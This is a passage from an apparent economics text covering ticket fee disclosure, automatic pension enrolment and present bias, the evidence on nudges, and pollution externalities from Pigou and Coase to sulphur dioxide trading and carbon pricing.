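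Evidence on how the rule affected sales comes mainly from StubHub. The company estimated a one-time drop of 10%, according to *Story Stocks* (2025), and Sacra's *FTC All-In Pricing Reduced StubHub Demand* describes this as a fall in the North American resale market. In the 2015 experiment, visitors who saw the full price spent about 17% less than those who did not. We would expect a smaller effect now that visitors can no longer leave for a site that hides its fees. But StubHub has a reason to blame the rule when explaining weak results to investors, and its fees and customers may have changed since 2015.

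Total sales can't settle the question. StubHub (2025) reported that the value of tickets sold rose 11% in the third quarter of 2025, or 24% if Taylor Swift's tour is excluded from the previous year's sales. StubHub (2026) reported a 34% rise in the second quarter of 2026, which included the football World Cup. These totals also don't show what happened to ticket prices. The number of seats at a match is nearly fixed, so once buyers notice the fee, resellers should have to lower their asking prices to sell their tickets. Part of any fall in StubHub's sales would then be money fans saved.

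## Saving for retirement by default

A ticket buyer who overlooks a fee chooses without knowing the full price. Employees offered a company pension usually have the facts in a booklet, but whether they save still depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing.

### How a patient planner saves

In the life-cycle model, which economists have used since the 1950s, a person plans her spending over her whole life. In a simple version she chooses how much to spend each year, c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, to maximise

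u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

while spending no more in total than her lifetime income, allowing for interest. The number δ, usually a little below 1, measures her patience. If δ is 0.97, she gives next year's utility 97% of the weight she gives this year's.

An extra dollar is worth less to her in a year when she is spending a lot, so she tries to keep her spending even. Suppose she earns $60,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for 20 years on a state pension of $24,000 a year. If there is no interest and δ is 1, she has $2.88 million to spread over 60 years. She spends $48,000 a year and saves $12,000 a year while she works.

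An employee's best saving rate depends on things like her salary and her pension, not on the default her employer chose. If changing the default takes half an hour, it should affect only people who hardly care either way. Many American employers add 50 cents to every dollar an employee saves, up to 6% of pay. For someone earning $40,000, this match is worth up to $1,200 a year, far more than she earns in half an hour.

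### One company before and after April 1998

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied the 401(k) plan at a large American health care and insurance company. A 401(k) is a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up, pick a contribution rate and choose their investments. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically at 3% of pay, in a low-risk money market fund, unless they declined. They could change the rate or the fund at any time.

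Madrian and Shea compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months.

| | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| All employees in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| White employees in the plan | 43% | 88% |
| Black employees in the plan | 22% | 81% |
| Pay group with the lowest participation | 13% | 80% |
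| Pay group with the highest participation | 68% | 95% |
| Average contribution of those in the plan | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

The company had also dropped a rule that made new employees wait a year before joining, but this seems to have made little difference. Among employees who had to sign up themselves, 48.7% of those who had faced the waiting period were in the plan after 15 to 27 months, compared with 49.4% of those who could join earlier.

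The last row of the table is less encouraging than the rest. Of the automatically enrolled employees who stayed in the plan, 76% were saving exactly 3%, a rate that only about one in ten participants had picked for themselves. Some of these people would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of all the new employees were saving 3% when they would otherwise have joined on their own and chosen a different rate, usually a higher one. Saving per employee, calculated as participation times the average contribution, rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

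Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea, who report simulations in which employees who stick to the default have less in their accounts after a few years than employees in a plan they have to join themselves.

### Enrolling next month, every month

The life-cycle model assumes unlimited self-control. In 1997 David Laibson proposed a small change that drops this assumption. A person now maximises

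u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1, this is the standard model. If β is lower, she marks down everything that happens after today by the same extra factor. Economists call this present bias. It differs from ordinary impatience because it makes her change her mind. She gives tomorrow βδ times the weight of today, but she gives the day after tomorrow δ times the weight of tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she no longer agrees with the plan she made for it.

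Suppose a worker has to spend a dull evening reading about funds before she can enroll. She would pay $60 to avoid that evening, and each month in the plan is worth $20 to her in old age. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.7. If she enrolls tonight, she counts the evening as $60. If she leaves it for a month, she counts the evening as 0.7 × $60 = $42 and the lost month of saving as 0.7 × $20 = $14. The total is $56, which is less than $60, so she waits.

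She sincerely intends to enrol next month. Tonight, enrolling in one month seems to cost 56 and enrolling in two months 42 + 28 = 70, so next month looks like the best time. But when next month arrives, she faces the same choice and puts it off again. After a year she has lost $240 by putting off a $60 chore. With a β of 1 she would have enrolled on the first evening, because waiting a month would have cost her 80.

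She can keep delaying only if she wrongly expects to enrol next month. If she knew she would put off enrolling again, she would compare 60 with 70 and enrol tonight. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 how much this self-knowledge matters. In this example, a worker who foresees her own delays will put off enrolling for a month at most. A company could get the same result by accepting forms only every second month, because missing a date would then cost her 70.

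### Procrastination, inattention, advice or cost

Present bias is only one explanation of the default effect. Employees might never think about the plan, just as the shoppers in the Californian supermarket didn't think about sales tax. They might take the default as advice. Or deciding might take so much time and effort that sticking with the default makes sense.

Inattention can't fully explain the problem. In a survey that James Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Andrew Metrick reported in 2002, 68 of every 100 employees said they were saving too little. Twenty-four planned to raise their contributions within two months, but only three did so in the next four months. This is what we would expect if workers intend to act but keep putting it off.

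Madrian and Shea thought that many employees took the default as investment advice from the company. This would be sensible for someone with only a vague idea of her best saving rate, just as someone unsure of a probability might sensibly lean towards a typical value. But the company also matched contributions up to 6% of pay, which looks like a recommendation to save 6%, and most automatically enrolled employees stayed at the default 3%. Most of them had not yet qualified for the match, but that explains little of the difference. Most of the earlier employees had no match at that stage either, yet 30% of participants among them chose 6% and only 11% chose 3%.

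The best case for the standard model is that a worker loses little by joining late. She can save more in later years, and if she leaves her job soon, she may have to give up her employer's contributions, which in many plans fully belong to her only after several years (a process called vesting). *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane with slow vesting, realistic job changes and a cost of $250 each time a worker joins, leaves or changes her contribution. Even without present bias, new employees in that model are slow to join a plan they have to sign up for and slow to leave one that enrols them.

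Choukhmane also found that workers whose employer enrols them automatically are less likely than other workers to save in their next job if they have to sign up there. This fits his account well, since people who have already saved have less reason to sign up quickly. It is harder to explain if people just passively accept the default.

But $250 is a lot for an evening's paperwork, and the cost may partly reflect procrastination. The company that Madrian and Shea studied is also a difficult case for this model, because its match vested unusually quickly. About half of the employees who had to sign up still had not joined the plan after 15 to 27 months, although all of them qualified for the match by then. Someone earning $30,000 was giving up as much as $900 a year. Some of them may have badly needed the cash, but it is hard to believe that half the workforce did.

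A company can also require new employees to say yes or no to joining its retirement plan. In 2009 Gabriel Carroll and four co-authors reported that such a requirement raised enrolment at one company by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in plan. Choosing took the same effort under both rules, but the requirement made it harder to put off, so procrastination explains the difference better than the effort of deciding does.

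### What remains after a career of job changes

The early studies mostly followed people who stayed with one employer. Choi and colleagues estimated how much automatic saving would add over a whole career. They used records from nine American firms that introduced, between 2005 and 2011, automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

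They calculated what each employee's account would have held when she left, assuming a return of 5% a year, and subtracted any employer money she forfeited and any cash she would have taken out. They then calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the remaining balance. The average of these rates is the long-run saving rate if people behave the same way in every later job and every later employer has the same plan.

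A reader of the early papers might have extrapolated from the first year of employment, which gives an average savings gain of 2.6% of income across the nine firms. The full calculation gives 0.6%. For someone who earns $40,000 a year for 40 years, at 5% interest, that is the difference between about $126,000 and $29,000 in extra savings at retirement. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, and automatic increases added only 0.2% more. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that the estimated gain at the firms that introduced both together fell from 3.5% to 0.8%.

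Much of the early gain disappeared because employees who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those who were enrolled automatically. Most of the automatic increases would have happened anyway, and many employees refused them. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Researchers had previously put acceptance at about 85%, mostly from data that ended before the first increase was due.

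Job changes account for the rest of the loss. At these firms, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years, many of them before the employer's contributions were fully theirs. Leavers took out 42% of their balances as cash, usually paying income tax and a 10% penalty. Automatically enrolled employees were more likely to leave with a small balance, and the law let employers close accounts under $1,000 by default and post a cheque.

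Nine firms are a small sample, and the new employees differed somewhat between the two years. Vanguard, a large pension administrator, reports that around 60% of its customers' employees accept automatic increases. When Choi and colleagues assumed a similar acceptance rate, the gain from combining the two policies rose to 1.1% of income, still far below the early figures. Other large samples show cash withdrawals on a similar scale.

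Workers may offset some of the money that stays in their accounts by borrowing. Choi and colleagues cite a large 2024 study of Britain's national scheme by John Beshears and others, who found that extra unsecured debt, such as credit card balances, offset about 20% of the new pension saving. An earlier study had found no significant effect on such debt, but it was too imprecise to rule out one of this size. Interest on the debt could cancel much of the return on the saving. If a worker saves $100 at 5% and borrows $20 more at 20%, her $4 of interest nearly cancels her $5 return, though an employer's match would leave her well ahead. But automatically enrolled workers in the British study also became less likely to get into financial distress and more likely to have a mortgage, so the debt doesn't seem to have pushed many of them into trouble.

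Madrian and Shea's finding about participation still stands, but these results make the life-cycle model look better over decades than over the first year, because people undo much of the default's effect. The withdrawals are harder to explain with the model. A worker between jobs may have good reason to pay a penalty for cash, but a patient planner should seldom need to. Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Peter Maxted have shown that present bias can explain both the initial inertia and the later spending.

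Since 2025, the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 has required most new 401(k) plans in the United States to enrol employees and raise their contributions automatically.

### Large effects in journals, small ones in government

Automatic enrolment became the leading example of a nudge, a term Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge predictably changes behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, while forbidding nothing and hardly altering financial incentives. Other examples include reminders, simpler forms and letters that tell people what their neighbours do. More than 200 government teams were using such methods by 2017.

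In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial run by two of the largest American government nudge teams. They compared 126 of these randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people doing what the researchers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government teams' trials.

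The difference in sample size helps to explain this. In an earlier version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the typical journal trial gave the nudge to 484 people and the typical government trial to about 10,000. With 484 people, an estimate generally has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge adds one point and researchers write up only significant successes, every published estimate will be at least four times the true effect. The journals contained over four times as many results just above the threshold for significance as just below it. The government teams recorded their failures too, and their results showed no such jump.

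DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, since academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. A gain of 1.4 points can still be worth having when adding a sentence to a letter costs almost nothing. But academics had overrated these trials. In a survey, the median forecast for the government teams was 4 points, compared with 1.95 among people who ran nudges for a living.

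These figures provide very little evidence about pensions, because the main comparison excludes changes to defaults. The government teams had tried such changes in only one trial.

### The dispute over the average nudge

Researchers had a similar argument over a wider collection of studies. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 67th.

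Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, re-analysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. The data were about equally likely whether or not there was an average effect, so the title is accurate, but they found no evidence against an effect either. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11 and the evidence slightly favoured a real effect. The results were much clearer for financial decisions, where they estimated an effect of zero with no variation between studies. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults.

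In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They stressed how much nudges vary, and named defaults as one of the few kinds that can be expected to work consistently.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected to the averaging itself. The largest effect on food choices in the collection, 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more. The smallest, −0.24, came from a study of a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Averaging the two doesn't help anyone planning a nudge. They also thought it implausible that every financial nudge has an effect of exactly zero, since the category includes a study of defaults in car insurance.

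Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also criticises the correction methods for assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of published estimates are positive, placing the centre of that curve near zero implies that a great many nudges backfired and were never published. The data would look much the same if most nudges did a little good, a few did a lot and hardly any did harm. In the fitted models, the positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the method.

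The criticism of the bell curve is sound, but an average of only the positive effects has to be positive. That average is little help to an official who can't tell in advance which nudges will work. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that researchers can't reliably predict this either. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) pooled 269 earlier reviews of nudges, financial incentives and training. The average effect was 0.173 before correcting for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards, again with large differences between studies.

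The government trials are the best guide to the effect of the average letter or email, because DellaVigna and Linos didn't have to guess at unpublished results. But automatic enrolment raised participation from 37% to 86%, which is far too large a jump for publication bias to explain. The doubt about automatic enrolment is how much money savers still have from it decades later.

### What does the worker prefer?

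Suppose the people hired before and after April 1998 were alike, and nobody would do the opposite of whatever the default was. Then 37% of employees save under either rule, 14% stay out under either rule, and 49% follow the default. We can use revealed preference to infer what the first two groups want, but the third group's choices imply that they want to save under one rule and don't want to under the other.

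Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would not use psychological evidence about these workers to choose an economic model. In their essay "The Case for Mindless Economics", they wrote that "standard economics focuses on revealed preference because economic data come in this form". According to the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they don't mind economists taking ideas from psychology, but they object to using psychological evidence to accept or reject economic models, or to set up a new standard of welfare such as happiness.

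This position is stronger than it looks. A $250 switching cost and present bias can both explain why people follow the default, and they have different implications for welfare, but more data on choices can help to tell them apart. The company that made its employees say yes or no provided such data, and no brain scans were needed. But the worker in the example would rather enrol next month than in two months, and when the month comes she would rather wait. Even an economist who knew every choice she will ever make would have to decide which preference should count. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that economists are not therapists and need not decide, but her employer still has to choose a default.

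In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to base judgments about what is better for people on their choices as far as possible. In their framework, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, this ranking has no cycles, so there is always an option to recommend. Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that the approach avoids unverifiable claims about people's hidden aims.

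The criterion doesn't settle which rule is better for the 49%, though, since each of them would save under one rule and not under the other. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let economists discard choices that people made under a misunderstanding. Chetty and his co-authors did much the same when they ignored choices made while the price tag left out the tax. If an employee stayed out because she thought she could never leave the plan, few people would object to ignoring that choice. But a procrastinator may understand the plan perfectly and be wrong only about what she will do next month. It isn't obvious that this error justifies ignoring her wish for a free evening tonight. Mistakes are also hard to identify, as Bernheim's conflicting tests on gambles showed.

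Thaler and Sunstein are more willing to judge which default is better. They point out that an employer can't avoid having a default, because when people must sign up for a plan, the default is not saving. They think the employer should pick the default that makes employees better off by the employees' own standards. In their early work, Thaler and Sunstein took this to mean what people would choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. They call this approach libertarian paternalism because anyone who disagrees can opt out.

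Nobody can observe that ideal choice, so one of their practical suggestions is to pick the default that the fewest people reject. Automatic enrolment passes this test, because 14% opted out of it, while 37% joined when they had to sign up themselves. But the test can't distinguish people who approve of a default from people who never get round to leaving it. The 3% contribution rate would also pass, because most people stayed on it, although few had chosen it for themselves.

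Requiring a decision is a better test. If it had also raised enrolment by 28 points at Madrian and Shea's company, 65% of employees would have joined. The 49% of employees who followed the default would then include 28% who would join if asked and 21% who would decline. This split is only rough because the figures come from different companies. It suggests that automatic enrolment gives most of these workers what they would choose if they had to decide, but also enrols a large minority who would decline. Some of that minority may have expensive debts to repay first.

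Robert Sugden rejects the search for the worker's true preference. In a 2016 article with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued that behavioural economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person, whose wishes they could learn by stripping away the psychology. Psychologists have found no such agent. If someone's wish to save depends on how the question is worded, there may be no further fact about what she really wants. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden proposes that economists should instead help people have as many opportunities as possible for voluntary exchange, whether or not their preferences are consistent.

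The objection is serious for anyone who calculates welfare from corrected preferences. It is less persuasive here because most employees in the survey said they saved too little. Sugden's own standard is also little help in choosing a default, because employees have the same options whether they must sign up or may opt out, apart from a few minutes of paperwork.

It does matter for the policies that may come next. Because workers withdraw so much of the money when they change jobs, Choi and colleagues suggest making old retirement accounts harder to empty and carrying a worker's contribution rate over to her next employer. They also cite a model by Beshears and others in which, if present bias varies enough between people, the best system locks away a large part of everyone's wealth until retirement. Workers would lose an option they use heavily, and those who need cash between jobs would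 suffer most. A voluntary lock would satisfy Sugden. But a worker who believes she will enrol next month probably also believes she will leave her pension alone, so she sees no need for a lock.

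## Factory smoke, sulphur dioxide and carbon: charging for harm to others

While a worker who puts off joining a pension plan mostly harms her older self, a factory owner who lets soot drift over a town harms people who neither work for him nor buy from him. Economists worked out long ago that governments could charge for such harm, but they gave the idea little attention for decades, and voters have often disliked it.

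### Pigou's tax

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou compared two measures of what an investment yields. The private net product is what the investor gets, and the social net product also includes what everyone else gains or loses. Soot makes the social product smaller than the private one, while a lighthouse or a scientific discovery makes it larger. The parties to a contract can't fix this by changing its terms, because the harm falls on someone outside the contract. Pigou therefore wanted the state to intervene, most obviously with "bounties and taxes" (quoted in Medema 2020, *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*).

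Suppose a town's brickworks can make any number of tonnes at a cost of $20 each, and the most anyone would pay for the last tonne is

P = 100 − Q

where Q is the number of tonnes sold in a week. Competition pushes the price down to $20, so buyers take 80 tonnes. But each tonne also does $30 of soot damage to the neighbours, so its full cost is $50. Only the first 50 tonnes are worth that much to anybody. The other 30 are worth less than they cost, by an amount that rises from nothing to $30 and averages $15. The town loses 30 × $15 = $450 a week on them.

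A Pigouvian tax equals the external cost of one more unit, here $30. It raises the price to $50, and buyers purchase only 50 tonnes.

| Per week | No tax | Tax of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes sold | 80 | 50 |
| What bricks are worth to buyers, minus what they pay | $3,200 | $1,250 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $1,500 |
| Soot damage | −$2,400 | −$1,500 |
| Total | $800 | $1,250 |

The tax removes the whole $450 loss but not all the soot, because the remaining bricks are worth more than their full cost. Even if the town returns all the tax revenue to the buyers, they end up $450 worse off in total, while the neighbours gain $900.

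The town doesn't need to know the damage exactly. A tax of $20 would leave sales at 60 tonnes and remove $400 of the $450 loss. But a tax of $60 would cut sales to 20 tonnes and waste as much as having no tax. Buyers must also notice the tax. If the town added it at the till and buyers reacted to only 35% of it, as shoppers did in the Californian supermarket, they would still buy almost 70 tonnes.

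### Three decades of footnotes

Steven Medema, a historian of economics at Duke University, shows that defenders of economics are only half right when they tell critics, as they often do, that economists have had the problem of pollution covered since 1920. The idea was in print by then, and it was older than Pigou. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had discussed such harms in the nineteenth century, though both feared that government action might make matters worse. But Medema found almost no discussion of these harms in the journals published between 1920 and the mid-1950s. Smoke mostly came up in passing, in articles about something else.

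Books on welfare economics, the branch that judges whether an economy serves people well, did little better. Abba Lerner ignored external effects in *The Economics of Control* (1944). Melvin Reder gave them six pages in 1947, including the example of a factory whose smoke dirties a nearby laundry, and then assumed them away. I. M. D. Little complained that they destroyed the precision of the analysis. A few economists protested. In a review of Lerner's book, James Meade listed smoke among a range of effects that required state control. In 1952 William Baumol accused his colleagues of dismissing such effects as "freakish exceptions", and suspected that this suited defenders of the existing order.

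When theorists returned to the subject in the 1950s, they treated it as a flaw in the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. In 1952 Meade gave the example of an orchard whose blossom feeds a neighbour's bees. Tibor Scitovsky thought in 1954 that firms rarely affected each other in this way, and that regulations usually took care of smoke and noise, though a smog had killed thousands of people in London less than two years earlier. Francis Bator, who introduced the word "externality" in 1957, also thought these effects unimportant and left them out of his model.

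Medema suggests that the neglect arose partly because the Depression and the war made smoke look like a minor problem, and partly because economists were increasingly occupied with proving results about ideal markets. Interest in real pollution came back in the late 1950s through applied work on fisheries, crowded roads, water supplies and dirty air, and grew quickly as the public began to worry about the environment. In the 1960s, more than 450 articles in the journals archived by JSTOR discussed externalities. But in 1969, Robert Ayres and Allen Kneese complained that economists still tended to see externalities as exceptional.

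Medema's evidence comes from publications, and economists may have discussed Pigou's tax more in lectures than in print. Still, the defenders confuse two senses of "left out". From 1920, economic theory could account for pollution, but for more than thirty years economists left it out of nearly all the models they used.

### The rancher and the farmer

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase attacked Pigou's approach on different grounds. He argued that stopping the factory from harming its neighbours harms the factory's owner, so the question is which harm to allow. Economists had usually asked how to stop the factory instead. His example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat a crop worth $1 a ton.

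| Steers in the herd | Crop lost in a year | Loss from the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose the rancher's first two steers earn him more than the damage they do, but a third would earn him $2 and do $3 of damage. If the law makes him pay for damage, he keeps two. If the law lets cattle roam, he would like to keep three, but the farmer would pay up to $3 to prevent this, and the rancher would accept anything above $2. They agree on, say, $2.50, and the rancher again keeps two. If the third steer would earn $4, he keeps it under either law, so in both examples the law determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

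Bargaining can also lead to solutions that people would miss if they looked only at the rancher. A fence costs $9 a year, so it is worth building once the herd reaches four. Or suppose a field yields a crop worth $12 that costs $10 to grow, and cattle eat $3 of it. If the rancher pays for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting, even though he spends $10 to harvest $9 worth of crop. Both would be better off if the rancher paid the farmer $2.50 to leave the field empty.

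This is the Coase theorem, which the experiments with coffee mugs tested. Besides free bargaining, it requires the law to define clearly who holds which right, because otherwise there is nothing to trade. It also requires people to value a right equally whether or not they already own it, which the mug experiments put in doubt. In *Of Coase & Cattle* (1986), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson called the theorem's assumptions heroic. When he studied cattle disputes in Shasta County, California, he found that neighbours rarely bargained over their legal rights. They mostly followed a local custom that the owner of the animals is responsible, regardless of the law. The law therefore made little difference, as Coase's model predicts, but because of custom rather than bargaining.

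### A million neighbours

Coase thought bargaining was costly because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours may manage this in an afternoon, but it is much harder when soot affects a whole city.

Suppose soot does $10 of harm a year to each of a million residents, and a filter would cost the factory $6 million. The filter is worth having. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents could pay for the filter with $6 each. But if organising the payment costs another $5 each, the total is $11, and they are better off living with the soot. Even if organising is cheap, each resident does best by keeping her $6 and letting the others pay.

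Giving the residents a right to clean air creates the opposite problem. Suppose the filter costs $15 million, so putting up with the soot is cheaper for the town. The factory could offer each resident $12 to accept the soot, but if it needs everyone's consent, any one resident can refuse to sign until she gets most of the savings. Many victims of climate change haven't been born yet, so they can't bargain.

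Coase accepted much of this. He thought that economists generally overrated government regulation and that doing nothing would often be the cheapest option, but he wrote that regulation seemed particularly likely to help in cases like smoke, where many people are involved. People who cite his article as proof that private bargains can deal with air pollution overlook this exception.

### Arrow's missing markets

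Kenneth Arrow's *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969) combined these ideas with the theorem about efficient markets by treating each person's effect on each other person as a separate good. With n people and m ordinary goods, there are then n²m goods. In a town of 1,000 people who all burn coal, coal alone becomes a million goods, including "the effect of Smith's coal fire on Jones". If every one of these had a price, the theorem would apply and the outcome would be efficient, so an externality can be seen as a missing market.

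Arrow gave two reasons why these markets don't form. First, a seller has to be able to withhold a good from people who don't pay, and nobody can supply clean air to one person without also supplying it to the neighbours. Second, each market would have only one buyer and one seller, so no competition would push the price to the right level. He thought a lighthouse showed the second problem better than the first. If only one ship is in range at a time, the keeper can switch off the light when a ship hasn't paid, but the keeper and the captain still have to bargain over the price.

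Arrow also pointed out that if some people spend money on campaigns to ban other people's private behaviour, that behaviour apparently lowers the campaigners' utility. Treating their disapproval as an external cost would justify taxing anything that enough people dislike. Economists have never fully resolved this difficulty. They can avoid it only by deciding that some preferences don't count, and they can't use revealed preference to decide which.

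Arrow's account suggests that governments have a second remedy besides a tax. They can create the missing market themselves.

### Trading sulphur dioxide

The United States did this with sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 limited total emissions and divided the limit into allowances of one ton each. The government gave these to power companies for free. A company that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more from others, and one that emitted less could sell or save its spares. Under the older approach, regulators typically set the same emission limit for a whole class of plants or told them what equipment to install. If one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another for $500, moving the cut to the first plant saves $400 and leaves the air no dirtier overall.

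Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, review how this worked. The first phase, from 1995, applied to the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000, a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level, applied to about 3,200 units. Monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. Companies had to pay $2,000 for each ton they had no allowance for, and nearly all complied. Between 1990 and 2004, power-station emissions fell by 36%, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, while electricity generated from coal rose by 25%. By 2010 emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons.

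The programme cost substantially less than forecast before it started. Estimates of the savings over conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%, depending on which regulation is used for comparison. Trading was not the only reason for the low cost. Congress had deregulated railways in 1976 and 1980, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations further east. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to this. Cheap low-sulphur coal would also have lowered the cost of some conventional rules, but not of one that made every plant install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the smoke.

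Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion, whereas some economists had predicted in 1990 that the two would be roughly equal. Over 95% of the benefits come from better human health. This was unexpected because researchers in 1990 did not fully understand that sulphur dioxide turns into fine particles that kill people. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than hoped.

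This was therefore not strictly a Pigouvian policy. Nobody had a credible estimate of the benefits at different caps, so Congress mainly chose a limit just short of the point where further cuts were expected to become much more expensive. It also gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to tighten the cap when the health evidence arrived. In 2005 the EPA tried to tighten it another way, and the price of allowances rose above $1,200 a ton. Several states and power companies sued. In July 2008 a federal court ruled against the EPA's plan, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The EPA then wrote rules that limited each state's emissions separately and allowed little trading between states, so hardly anyone needed the national allowances, and their price had fallen to 56 cents by the 2012 auction.

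The programme still formally exists, and each year the EPA auctions a small reserve of 2.8% of the allowances (EPA, 2026). At the EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025), a single bidder bought all 125,000 allowances for immediate use at one cent each. The EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) attracted no bids. The market collapsed because stricter rules had made the cap irrelevant, not because pollution had returned.

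### Industries that do more damage than they earn

The price of an allowance in the good years measured the cost of avoiding a ton of sulphur dioxide, not the harm the ton did. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated that harm in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*. They started with American emissions in 2002, added one ton of a pollutant at one place, and used a model of winds, chemistry and population to calculate the increase in national damage. They repeated this for about 10,000 sources and six pollutants, then multiplied the damage per ton by each industry's emissions to get a total of $184 billion a year.

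They then compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is its sales minus what it spends on supplies from other firms. The damage was clearly larger in seven industries.

| Industry | Damage (billion dollars) | Damage divided by value added |
|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Oil-fired power stations | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Coal-fired power stations | 53.4 | 2.2 |
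| Stone quarrying | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Marinas | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Petroleum and coal products other than fuel from refineries | 0.7 | 1.4 |

These figures leave out climate damage. Most of the harm is early death from fine particles, so the result depends heavily on how deadly the particles are and the dollar value placed on a life. Muller and colleagues used $6 million per death for an average worker and less for older people. With other assumptions about health, and with carbon dioxide included, the damage from coal-fired power ranges from 0.8 to 5.6 times its value added.

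The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* cautions that these findings do not mean the country should close these industries. If coal-fired power stations had to pay for the damage they cause, they would pollute less, charge more and sell less, and their remaining output might well be worth its full cost. Similarly, the untaxed brickworks caused $2,400 of damage a week, more than its $1,600 in sales, yet its efficient output was 50 tonnes, not zero. Sewage works pose a further problem because their fees probably understate the value of clean water. The coal result is more worrying because, for most plants, the damage from another ton of sulphur dioxide exceeded the price of an allowance, which means that even a successful trading programme had left the cap much too high.

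The study also bears on national accounts, which cover market transactions and so by definition exclude external costs. If power stations ruin a farmer's berries, the accounts still get the national total right because they record fewer berries, but they attribute the loss to farming instead of power generation. If the smoke shortens people's lives, the accounts record no loss. American government statisticians began building environmental accounts in 1994, but Congress stopped the work. The omission was a political decision, and economists had the theory and methods to include these costs.

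### A price on carbon

Carbon dioxide is better suited than soot to a tax or a trading system, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released. The European Union adopted a trading system for carbon dioxide in 2003, influenced by the American sulphur programme. In 2010, governments put a price on 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*.

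By 2026, carbon taxes and trading systems covered just over 29% of all greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). There were 87 such policies, and they raised more than $107 billion in 2025. The average price had doubled in ten years but was still low. A litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so $21 a tonne adds about 5 cents to its price. Averaged over all emissions, including those with no price, the figure is about $6 a tonne, far below most recent estimates of the damage. The average price in Europe and Central Asia was much higher, at $68 a tonne, and these countries collected over 85% of the revenue, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

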